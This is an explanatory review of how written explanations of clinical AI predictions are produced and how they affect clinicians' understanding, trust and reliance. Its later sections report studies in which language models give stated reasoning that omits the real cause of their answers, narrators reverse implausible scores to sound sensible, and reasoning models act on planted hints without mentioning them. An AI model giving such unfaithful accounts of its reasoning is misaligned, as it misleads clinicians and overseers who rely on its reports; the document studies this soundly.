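# Written explanations of AI predictions for clinicians: effects on understanding, trust and decisions

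## What a written explanation is and what it is meant to do

Clinical prediction models are computer programs that use patient data, such as blood results, vital signs or an X-ray, to produce a diagnosis or an estimate of risk. A clinician then has to decide whether to act on that output. To help with this decision, many systems display more information beside the prediction, increasingly as text. A written explanation, called a natural-language explanation in the research literature, gives a clinician reasons for a model's prediction in sentences. It may stand alone or accompany a chart or a marked-up image. The hope is that seeing the reasons will help clinicians accept sound predictions and catch bad ones.

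### One prediction in four forms

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A model uses her chest X-ray, blood results and vital signs to estimate a 78% probability of pneumonia.

A doctor might see only a prediction, such as "Pneumonia, 78%". Experiments use this prediction-only display as the baseline for judging explanations. The doctor has to work out the rest, including which data mattered and whether the model had access to what the patient has just said.

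A bar chart of feature scores fills in some of this. Each score shows how much one input moved the prediction up or down. With SHAP, a widely used method, the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output. If the average is 30%, the chart might show +21 points for C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), +20 for the X-ray, +12 for low oxygen saturation and −5 for a normal white cell count, for a total of 78%. The scores account for the whole difference, but the reader still has to work out what they mean medically. C-reactive protein also rises in a flare of arthritis, for example, and the length of its bar doesn't help the reader decide which illness raised it here.

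A bar chart explaining a prediction cannot show factors the model leaves out. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 23 health professionals decided whether to admit or discharge fictional cancer patients with COVID-19, with help from a real tool called CORONET. For five patients, they saw a score from 0 to 3 on a colour bar, where a score below 1.0 meant discharge and a score above it meant admission. For another five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot comparing the patient with earlier ones. In each set, the researchers deliberately included one patient for whom CORONET wrongly recommended discharge. Christine, in the set with charts, needed admission because of her recent chemotherapy, but CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so participants had to take the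 chemotherapy into account themselves.

The usual display for images is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the prediction. On the 71-year-old's X-ray, it might be a warm-coloured patch over the base of the right lung. The patch shows the doctor where to look but not what the model detected there, and the model could have misinterpreted that region even if the patch is in the right place.

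The written version might read: "Pneumonia is likely. There is a patchy opacity at the base of the right lung, and the raised C-reactive protein and low oxygen saturation fit an infection." This names the finding and ties it to the diagnosis, as a colleague would, which the other displays largely leave to the doctor. She still has to check that the opacity is there, a step that is easy to overlook, and she cannot tell from the sentences whether the model's output depended on it. This is a concern because *Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper, summarises earlier experiments in which readers of long text explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely examining their accuracy or logic.

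A system can also combine written and visual explanations. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, had 85 doctors and medical students judge chest X-rays with the model's advice alone, with a saliency map added, with a written explanation added, and with both added.

### Comprehension, trust and reliance

Comprehension is what a reader can correctly say or infer about the prediction. A researcher could test the doctor's comprehension by asking her which input mattered most, or what would happen to the 78% if the C-reactive protein were normal. Asking her whether the explanation was clear measures subjective comprehension, which is her feeling of having understood. She can feel that she understood and still answer the test questions incorrectly.

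Trust is a reader's belief that the system can be depended on, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is how far the reader's decision follows the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction between trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and reliance, which concerns whether people act on that party's advice. Trust and reliance can differ. A doctor may follow a system she has little faith in because she has nobody else to ask, or overrule one she thinks highly of when treating a particular patient.

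Whether reliance is a good thing depends on the advice:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance: the clinician catches the error |

Sorting decisions into these cells is difficult. A doctor who had already settled on pneumonia before seeing the model agree goes in the top left cell without having relied on the model. This is a reason to record a decision both before and after the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis count 20 experiments out of 22 that used a protocol with more than one step. They also count 20 that recruited novices, so most of this evidence comes from people without expertise in the task.

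The table also shows why a rise in trust is not a gain in itself. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A doctor follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so she decides correctly in 56 + 18 = 74 cases. If an explanation raises her trust so that she follows both right and wrong advice ten percentage points more often, she decides correctly in 63 + 15 = 78 cases. But she is no better at telling right advice from wrong, and wrong advice now misleads her 15 times instead of 12. In a hospital where the same model is right in only 40 cases out of 100, the same rise in trust reduces her correct decisions from 68 to 66. Whether a uniform rise in trust helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy. If the explanation had instead led her to follow 90% of the right advice and only 30% of the wrong advice, she would have improved in both hospitals, with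 84 and 78 correct decisions.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice that draws on several kinds of data, found something close to a blanket rise in following advice, whether right or wrong. Adding text explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the experiment found no detectable difference between their effects on following right and wrong advice. Participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce. The paper warns against taking its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

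### Correctness, plausibility and faithfulness

One part of an explanation's quality is its correctness, meaning whether what it states about the patient or image is clinically true. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate this on a seven-point scale, separately from whether the model's advice was right. The two don't always match. On one X-ray, the model correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the airways), but the radiologists rated its explanations poorly. On another, it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs, but they rated its explanations highly. This is possible because a description of an X-ray can be accurate even when the diagnosis drawn from it is wrong.

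*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of the other two properties, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

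An explanation can be correct and plausible without giving the reason for the model's prediction. In an invented example, a model puts the probability of pneumonia at 78%, and the explanation reads, "Pneumonia is likely because there is a patchy opacity at the base of the right lung." The opacity is there, and any radiologist would accept it as a reason. But the model's prediction is based on the word "PORTABLE" in the corner of the image. Staff use a portable X-ray machine when a patient is too ill to stand, and such patients often have pneumonia, so the model has learned to use the word as a shortcut. The prediction stays at 78% if the opacity is erased from the image, but drops to 35% if the word is erased.

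This patient comes to no harm, because she has pneumonia and is treated for it. The explanation can still mislead a doctor about the next patient, a man with clear lungs and a portable X-ray, for whom the model also outputs 78%, because a doctor who read it has good reason to think that the model responds to lungs. For a single decision, correctness may matter more than faithfulness, since correctly pointing out an opacity is useful whether or not it influenced the prediction. But faithfulness matters a great deal for learning when to rely on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation is the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

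Jacovi and Goldberg argue that clinicians cannot rate faithfulness as radiologists rate correctness. A person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. Better decisions do not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with right answers, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system reached those answers. Faithfulness therefore needs tests on the model itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give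 different results.

### Text read off the rules

The first medical programs that explained their advice largely avoided this problem. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on infections and antibiotics, worked from if-then rules supplied by experts. Its explanations began as a debugging command that printed the current rule in programming code, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter on the project. The group then had the program translate the rule into English. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program prints that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, lists what it has already established, and gives the rule it is trying to apply: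 if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) for one family of bacteria. The physician can also type HOW to see where an established fact came from. For the Gram stain result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question. MYCIN could translate the rules it was using because they combined some 60 basic functions, each with a fill-in English template.

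Text that is faithful to a program can still be a poor explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, note that MYCIN could recommend two antibiotics together without mentioning that they reinforce each other, because the rule left that out. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. Its explanations came straight from its code, so they were consistent with it, but they dwelt on record-keeping steps and could not give the medical reasons for its advice. The programmer had used that medical knowledge to write the program but had not included it, since the program could run without it. The older alternative was to store ready-made sentences, but Swartout noted that someone could change the code without updating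 them. His own system, XPLAIN, generated the advisory program from a model of the medical facts and recorded how it did so. When a user questioned the program's request for a potassium level, XPLAIN could explain that low potassium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate 15 demands on computer advisers from −2 to +2. The ability to explain decisions ranked first, at 1.42, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second from last, at −0.45. The sample was local and partly self-selected, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 were the 41% who replied to a mailing around Stanford. The ratings also record what physicians said they wanted, which doesn't show how an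 explanation would affect their decisions. The wish for explanations has lasted, though, and in Wysocki and colleagues' experiment four decades later, 21 of the 23 participants called an explanation of the individual recommendation important, while 22 wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was.

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that a system should justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* also lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, along with understanding, debugging, education and acceptance, because physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on the advice. Persuasion was a fairly safe aim for MYCIN, since the text shown to the physician was the rule behind the advice. A neural network has no such rules to translate. Its output comes from a very large number of learned numerical weights,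 so the text explaining it needs another source, often a component that has learned to imitate explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg write that plausibility is the dominating property of this arrangement and that there is "no faithfulness guarantee".

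## How the text is produced

Developers whose systems have no readable rules can produce explanatory text in four main ways. The simplest is to compute feature scores and insert them into ready-made sentences. Developers can also train a text generator on sentences clinicians wrote, or have a language model describe the output of a separate predictive model. If a language model makes the prediction itself, they can display the reasoning it wrote before answering.

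### Templates filled with feature scores

The numbers in a template often come from SHAP. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) explain in *How good is my story?* that SHAP draws on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, which in SHAP are the model's inputs. SHAP estimates how much each input changes the output, averaged over the possible combinations of other inputs. In a model with only two inputs, one might be lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe illness. If adding the lactate level raises the output by 0.80 without the other input and by 0.60 with it, lactate's SHAP value is the average, 0.70.

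The scores for one patient add up as follows:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for patient x, φ₀ is its average output, and φ₁ to φₙ are the scores of the n inputs. For many risk models, f(x) is the log-odds of the risk, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the risk as a probability. Any value of the sum then converts to a risk between 0% and 100%.

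In an invented case, a model estimates the risk that a 74-year-old woman will need intensive care within 48 hours:

| | Score (log-odds) | Running total | Risk at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | | −2.44 | 8% |
| Lactate, 3.6 mmol/L | +0.70 | −1.74 | 15% |
| Respiratory rate, 26 a minute | +0.50 | −1.24 | 22% |
| Age, 74 | +0.34 | −0.90 | 29% |
| Normal blood pressure, 124/76 | −0.25 | −1.15 | 24% |

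A score in log-odds has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. Adding lactate first raises the risk by 7 points, from 8% to 15%, but adding it last would raise the risk by 10 points, from 14% to 24%. The score's effect on the odds is fixed, and a score of +0.70 doubles them.

To write the explanation, a program sorts the scores by size, groups them by sign and fills the gaps in a stock sentence:

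> The estimated risk is 24%, compared with an average of 8%. Lactate of 3.6 mmol/L (+0.70), respiratory rate of 26 (+0.50) and age of 74 (+0.34) increased the estimate. Blood pressure of 124/76 (−0.25) reduced it.

Unless the program has a bug, this text matches the scores. The usual problem is that readers misunderstand it. For example, a doctor could easily read +0.70 as a rise of 0.7 percentage points.

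Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give an example from lending in which the sign is just as easy to misread. The text reports a prediction of good credit risk, then names loan size as the most important feature, with a score of +0.13. A positive score pushes the prediction towards bad risk, so the loan size counted against the applicant, and four negative scores outweighed it. A reader would naturally assume that it counted in the applicant's favour. Cedro and Martens themselves criticise such text for listing what influenced a prediction without connecting those influences to explain why the model made it.

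Image models don't take named variables such as lactate or blood pressure as inputs, so their templates have to be filled with findings from the image. Kayser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, describes a system for hip fractures whose template-like text gave the location, severity and type of the fracture. Kayser objects that systems of this kind mostly describe an abnormality and do little to explain the diagnosis. Another system found the most similar training image that had the same labels and reused its report, so the doctor would read text that a radiologist had written about a different patient.

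### Generators trained on radiologists' sentences

Paying radiologists to write explanations is expensive, but their routine reports already contain many. Kayser therefore built MIMIC-NLE, a dataset of chest X-rays paired with explanatory sentences, from a public collection of 227,827 reports.

The sections of these reports that describe and interpret the images contained about 1.38 million sentences. Kayser discarded those with gaps left by anonymisation and those about follow-up or scanning technique, leaving about a million. Phrases such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for" helped to identify explanations, because radiologists use them to link what they see to a possible disease. An automatic labeller marked which of 14 categories, such as pneumonia or fracture, each sentence mentioned. Then 12 rules, based partly on a chart of medical relationships drawn up with a radiologist, determined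 which finding was the evidence and which the diagnosis. In "consolidation worrisome for pneumonia", for example, the consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) is the evidence. Removing duplicates and studies without a frontal image left 38,003 sentences, less than 3% of the original number. Kayser checked 100 of them and found 92 correct.

A system trained on this dataset has two parts. An image classifier turns the X-ray into a numerical summary and marks each of ten conditions as absent, uncertain or present. For each condition marked uncertain or present, a text generator receives the summary, the full set of predictions and the name of that condition, and writes a sentence. The generator is trained to reproduce the radiologist's sentence, so it learns what a radiologist would probably write about such an image and condition. This may differ from what the classifier based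 its prediction on.

Kayser trained the classifier and the text generator together, so that errors in the sentences also adjusted the classifier, with the aim of pushing it towards the features that radiologists use. The effect on accuracy was mixed. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 65.2 without a text generator, and 66.4, 64.6 and 62.5 with three different ones.

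An emergency doctor then rated sentences for 50 X-rays from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) without knowing where they came from. The best generator's sentences averaged 2.90, and those written by radiologists averaged only 3.20. This is weak evidence that the generator wrote nearly as well as radiologists, because a practising radiologist who rated the same sentences often disagreed with the doctor. The radiologists had also written their sentences with access to patient histories and earlier scans that the doctor did not have.

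Those earlier scans also caused one of the method's typical failures. Many sentences in the dataset describe a change, such as an "improved" consolidation, so a generator trained on them can report a change since a scan it never received. In the sample outputs, one generator explained pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) with "Findings suggesting mild pulmonary edema", which gives no evidence. Another, asked to explain a possible pneumonia, attributed the abnormalities to scarring and added that there was no infection. A third often produced generic sentences about opacities, the most common evidence in the dataset. It therefore scored highest on an automatic check that each sentence cited the same evidence as the radiologist, but the doctor gave it the lowest average rating.

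For a second version of the dataset, Kayser replaced the search for key phrases with another research group's automatic annotations, which mark when one finding suggests another. Of the 153,938 candidate sentences left after initial filtering, 72,144 compared the X-ray with an earlier one. Kayser removed these sentences entirely, because deleting only a word such as "increasing" can break a sentence or weaken the evidence it describes. The final version has 54,378 explanations and includes the patient's sex, age range and reason for the scan. A clinician checked 100 of the explanations and found one with the wrong diagnosis label and none that referred to information missing from the image. Removing the comparisons eliminates one reason a generator trained on this data might invent a patient's history, but it can still misread the X-ray.

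### Language models that narrate another model's output

A narrated explanation can start from the same feature scores as a template, but a language model writes the sentences. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses GPT-4o for this. Its prompt contains a short instruction, a note on what the model predicts, and a list of each feature's name, value and SHAP score. For a house whose 2,090 square feet of living space had a score of 16,382.07, the resulting narrative states that the space raises the predicted price by about $16,400.

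The invented patient's scores could produce this narration:

> This 74-year-old woman has a 24% risk of needing intensive care. Her lactate is high because sepsis is reducing the blood flow to her tissues, and this has tripled her risk. She is also breathing fast, and her age leaves her with less reserve.

It reads more like a colleague's summary than the template does, but it departs from the scores in several places:

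| In the narration | In the scores | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis is reducing blood flow and raising the lactate | The model received a lactate level and no diagnosis of sepsis | Adds a cause |
| The lactate has tripled the risk | All four inputs together tripled it; the lactate doubled the odds | Changes a magnitude |
| No mention of blood pressure | Normal blood pressure lowered the output by 0.25; without this, the risk would be 29% | Drops the opposing factor |
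| Age leaves her with less reserve | Age raised the output by 0.34, for no stated reason | Adds a cause |

Suppose the woman had a seizure shortly before the blood test. Seizures can raise lactate temporarily, so the template would still describe the model's calculation accurately, but the narration would give her doctor a false account of her illness. The missing blood pressure is harder to notice, because nothing in the text suggests that any evidence counted against the prediction.

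When a language model adds a cause to an explanation, the developer has often asked for it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told the model to state the order and direction of the four most important features, and to suggest why each might have contributed. In a narrative about football, the model added that the effect of scoring goals was "logical". Cedro and Martens recommend that narratives identify cause-effect mechanisms, and one of their measures of narrative quality uses the share of phrases such as "due to" and "as a result" in the text. Causal wording therefore improves a narrative's score whether or not the cause is real. Their own example mostly keeps to what the SHAP scores show, which is how features pushed the model's decision one way or the other. SHAP supports a causal statement about the model, such as "The lactate raised the model's estimate", but not one about the patient,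 such as "Sepsis raised the lactate".

To count errors, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from the narrative and compared these with the original table. In a trial, this check flagged all 60 narratives written from deliberately scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. The researchers then tested four language models on football, credit and student data. With detailed instructions, the models gave the right direction for 96% to nearly 100% of features, and people writing from the same instructions did so for about 97%. Rank errors were more common, with accuracy between 82% and 98%. With shorter instructions, accuracy on direction fell to between 77% and 92%.

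Errors were much more common when the scores were implausible. The researchers reversed the direction of every score, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to reduce a team's chance of an award. An accurate narration would have repeated these claims, but the language models restored the original, more sensible direction for 15% to 31% of features, depending on the model and the run. Ordinary error rates suggested about 4%. In the student data, the models most often made this change for past failures, where the reversed scores implied that failing more classes improved a student's prospects.

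This could be dangerous in a hospital. A model trained on flawed records might learn that a high lactate lowers the risk, and an accurate explanation would let doctors see the error. A narrator that reverses the score would hide the error by writing a medically sensible sentence. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen with clinical data, because the researchers created the implausible scores themselves and the language models date from 2024 or earlier. But it suggests that error rates measured on sensible predictions may be a poor guide to performance on strange ones.

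Matching the style that readers want can also reduce accuracy. Zytek and colleagues gave their narrator sample narratives to imitate and used a separately prompted GPT-4o to grade the results. With no samples, accuracy averaged 100% of the maximum grade, but the text was long and stiff. One handwritten sample made the text much shorter and more natural but lowered accuracy to 82%, and three or five samples lowered it to 78%. The samples can also include claims that the scores don't support. One, for a model that predicts whether a pupil will pass a class, includes the general claim that male students are more likely to fail, although a SHAP score shows only how being male affected that one prediction.

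Some of the low grades were probably mistakes by the grader. It agreed with people about accuracy on 96% of 50 test narratives, but it marked down a correct narrative about a mushroom and gave a whole set about PDF files zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that phrases such as "the larger file size" caused the zeros, because the grader had no information about typical sizes. For the same reason, a clinical narrator would need reference ranges before it could safely call a lactate "high". Zytek and colleagues suggest using the grader as a safeguard that replaces a poor narrative with the original chart, but this would be useful only if the grader were reliable on the data in question.

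None of their data were clinical, but similar designs have been applied in medicine. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes CLARITY-AI 2.0, a system for detecting abnormal heart rhythms with a wearable monitor. The device reduces each heartbeat to 40 measurements, and a remote server classifies the beat, computes the SHAP scores and has a language model turn them into a report. A separate program estimates the probability that somebody has tampered with the signal and adds a warning if that probability is too high. The system scored 0.985 out of a possible 1 for anomaly detection on a standard set of recordings. This score measures only the classifier, so it would not change if the written report contained errors.

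### When the label comes first

With both the trained generators and the narrators, a model usually fixes the label before the software writes the text. This is called label-conditioned generation. The generator is in effect given the instruction "This X-ray shows pneumonia; write the explanation", and it cannot report that the lungs look clear. If the label is wrong, the software still tries to write an explanation that supports it.

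Training can strengthen this tendency. Kayser's generators received the correct diagnosis with every training image, and a radiologist had seen something in the image that supported it. They were never trained on labels that the image did not support. The automatic evaluation also considered only explanations for correct predictions, so its scores do not apply to the text a doctor would see when the classifier is wrong.

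A narrator can also work without feature scores. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a classifier labelled photographs of skin, and GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, wrote reasons for the label. One photograph showed a harmless but irregular mole that the classifier had labelled as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. GPT-4V applied the usual warning signs of melanoma, writing, for example, that "The shape of one half does not match the other half." The researchers report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often cited ambiguous criteria that the image met only in part. Readers may find this harder to catch than an invented sign, because the picture partly supports it. The researchers also acknowledge that their prompt may have made the text sound more confident, so the tone may reflect their instructions as much as the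 method.

A generator that writes explanations for a fixed label doesn't always give good reasons. Kayser and colleagues used such a generator in their experiment. Radiologists gave low ratings to its explanations for a wrong diagnosis of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), and the poor text helped clinicians spot the error.

How much a convincing explanation helps a doctor judge whether a label is right depends on how often the generator writes equally convincing ones for wrong labels. Suppose a classifier is right in 70 cases out of 100, and its generator writes a convincing explanation for 90% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones. Of the 90 convincing explanations, 63 accompany a right label. That is 70%, the same as the classifier's accuracy, so a convincing explanation doesn't help the doctor judge whether the label is right. If the generator wrote convincing explanations for only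 45% of wrong labels, about 82% of the convincing explanations would accompany a right label, and the quality of the text would be a useful clue.

Developers have a good reason to produce the prediction before the explanation, since text written without the label might explain a different diagnosis. But it is a mistake to treat the explanation as a second opinion. A narration of SHAP scores is no more independent, because the scores always add up to the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If the invented patient's true risk were 3%, the same four scores would still add up to 24%, and the narration could still cite the high lactate.

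### A language model's reasoning for its own answer

When a language model makes the prediction itself, it can write its reasons before its answer. The input is the patient's case and a question, often with an instruction to think step by step, and the output is a series of steps followed by a diagnosis. The model writes the text piece by piece, and each piece can depend on everything before it, so the steps can influence the answer. Kayser and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2018, where it appeared under the name "explain-then-predict".

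According to Kayser's thesis, very large language models can reason step by step from a prompt alone, while smaller ones need training on examples of reasoning. Kayser found few applications of this method to medical images and set out to teach smaller models to reason about chest X-rays using radiologists' explanations. Kayser reports that larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved diagnostic accuracy, but also cites research that found only small gains from such reasoning outside mathematical subjects.

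If no label is fixed in advance, the model can in principle change its conclusion as it writes. This advantage disappears if the doctor asks, "Why is this pneumonia?" or if the system requests the diagnosis before the reasons, because the model is then again explaining a label that is already in the text.

A typical failure is an early mistake that carries through to the end. A model might mistake the shadow of a skin fold for the edge of a collapsed lung, reason correctly from there and recommend a chest drain that the patient doesn't need. A doctor can catch this by checking the first step against the X-ray. The written steps don't reveal a second kind of failure, in which they are medically sound but the model arrived at its answer in some other way. A developer can compare a narrated explanation with the table of scores behind it, but stated reasoning comes with no such table.

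## Whether the text reports what the model computed

Researchers can check a narrated explanation directly against the table of scores it describes. Stated reasoning has no such table, so they test it by changing the case or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes too.

### Checking a narration against its scores

The standard check, used by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, compares each factor's rank, direction and value in the text with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also sends any errors back for correction.

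The flawed narration of the 74-year-old woman's intensive care risk would pass this check. It ranked lactate, respiratory rate and age in the right order, correctly described all three as raising the risk, and gave her age correctly. But it also invented a diagnosis of sepsis, exaggerated the effect of lactate and left out her blood pressure, and the check covers none of these errors. Counting the factors mentioned would reveal the missing blood pressure only if the narrator had received a score for it. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), the narrator receives only the three largest scores. That study can detect one kind of invention, though, because the researchers trained the predictive model without protected attributes (characteristics such as sex or race), so any mention of them must come from the narrator.

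Even a narration that passes every check is only as informative as the scores. The scores can show that lactate raised the estimate, but not what the model had learned about lactate.

### Changing the patient

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first papers to show that a model's stated reasoning can omit what drove its answer. The researchers gave language models ambiguous questions about two people, with weak evidence that could make either person a slightly more plausible answer. According to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models' reasoning often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the characteristic behind the stereotype.

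In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) give an example based on that work. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender.

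The same test works on a clinical case. The one below is invented, but its design follows *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage that changes a patient's sex and first name while keeping the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. A 58-year-old arrives with chest tightness, nausea and sweating. A language model reads each version of the case 100 times and decides whether the patient needs an immediate ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity):

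| | Michael, a man | Karen, a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends an immediate ECG | 91 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Typical written reason | "Chest tightness with sweating suggests a cardiac cause." | "Nausea and chest tightness with stable vital signs suggest reflux." |
| Reasons that mention sex | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Suppose another 100 runs of Michael's case produce 89 recommendations. The count then varies by only a couple when the case stays the same, which is far too little to explain a gap of 27. Something about the swap changed the answers, yet the written reasons cite only symptoms that both patients have. A researcher could change the sex and the name one at a time to find out which made the difference, as *EQUITRIAGE* also does.

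A patient's sex can be a good medical reason for a different answer, so *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out complaints such as those related to pregnancy. But if sex influenced the answer and the text gives only other reasons, the text is misleading about the model, even if the influence was medically justified.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that the written reasons from two small language models left out a factor that had affected their answers. They identified an internal feature that responded to mentions of Black identity in hospital notes, but also to cocaine use and incarceration. They strengthened this feature while the models judged from 500 hospital summaries whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Strengthening a similar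 feature for white identity had little effect. None of the written reasons mentioned race, and one sample cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition instead. The prompt made the models state the patient's race first, so a reader would have seen the race without learning that it had affected the answer.

Because Ahsan and Wallace created this influence themselves, their experiment doesn't show how often race affects ordinary answers. Other studies have produced conflicting results on this. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a sentence stating a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions and gave them to six models. The answer changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons with the original questions. However, if a question didn't open with an age, the added sentence described the patient as 45 years old, even when the patient was a newborn. Ordinary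 variation in the models' answers could also account for much of the result. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), by Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, the same six models answered 150 exam questions ten times each, and on average about 12% of a model's answers to a question differed from its most common answer.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, controlled for this variation more carefully and found almost no differences. They compared each patient with a white man on the same case, using the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices). Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The evidence on opioids was less precise, and a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage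 points. Their results are a reason not to assume that every model treats patients differently by race or sex. They also recommend testing each configuration a hospital uses, because the models differed far more from one another than in their treatment of different patients.

### Comparing what mattered with what the text cites

Swapping one characteristic in a case tests only whether that characteristic affected the model's answer. Matton and colleagues developed a method that covers all the main facts in a case. A second language model lists the facts, such as the vital signs or a symptom, and writes new versions of the case that each leave out one of them. The model under test then answers every version 50 times.

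This gives two numbers for each fact. The causal effect (CE) measures how far the model's spread of answers shifts when the fact is missing, and is zero if the spread stays the same. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the fact as an influence on the answer. The faithfulness score for case x is the correlation between the two across all its facts:

F(x) = correlation(CE, EE)

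A score of 1 means that the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects. A score near 0 means that there is little relation between whether a fact is cited and whether it mattered, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to cite the facts that mattered less.

On 30 medical licensing questions, the average score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them close to 1. The uncertainty ranges were wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the three models could easily rank differently on another set of questions.

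One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. For Claude, the fact with the largest effect was her mental state on arrival, when she was alert and oriented, but its explanations never mentioned it:

| Fact | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
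|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who reads that the model based its answer on the vital signs might expect a different answer if they were normal. Based on these figures, she would do better to check whether the answer changes if the patient arrives confused.

### Planting a hint

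Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. They then check whether the model follows the hint and whether its reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, applied this test to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites this paper, among others, for the finding that models can act on a hint that their reasoning never mentions.

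Reasoning models may still be better than older ones at reporting what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The rate also depends on the type of hint. In a logic-puzzle experiment cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

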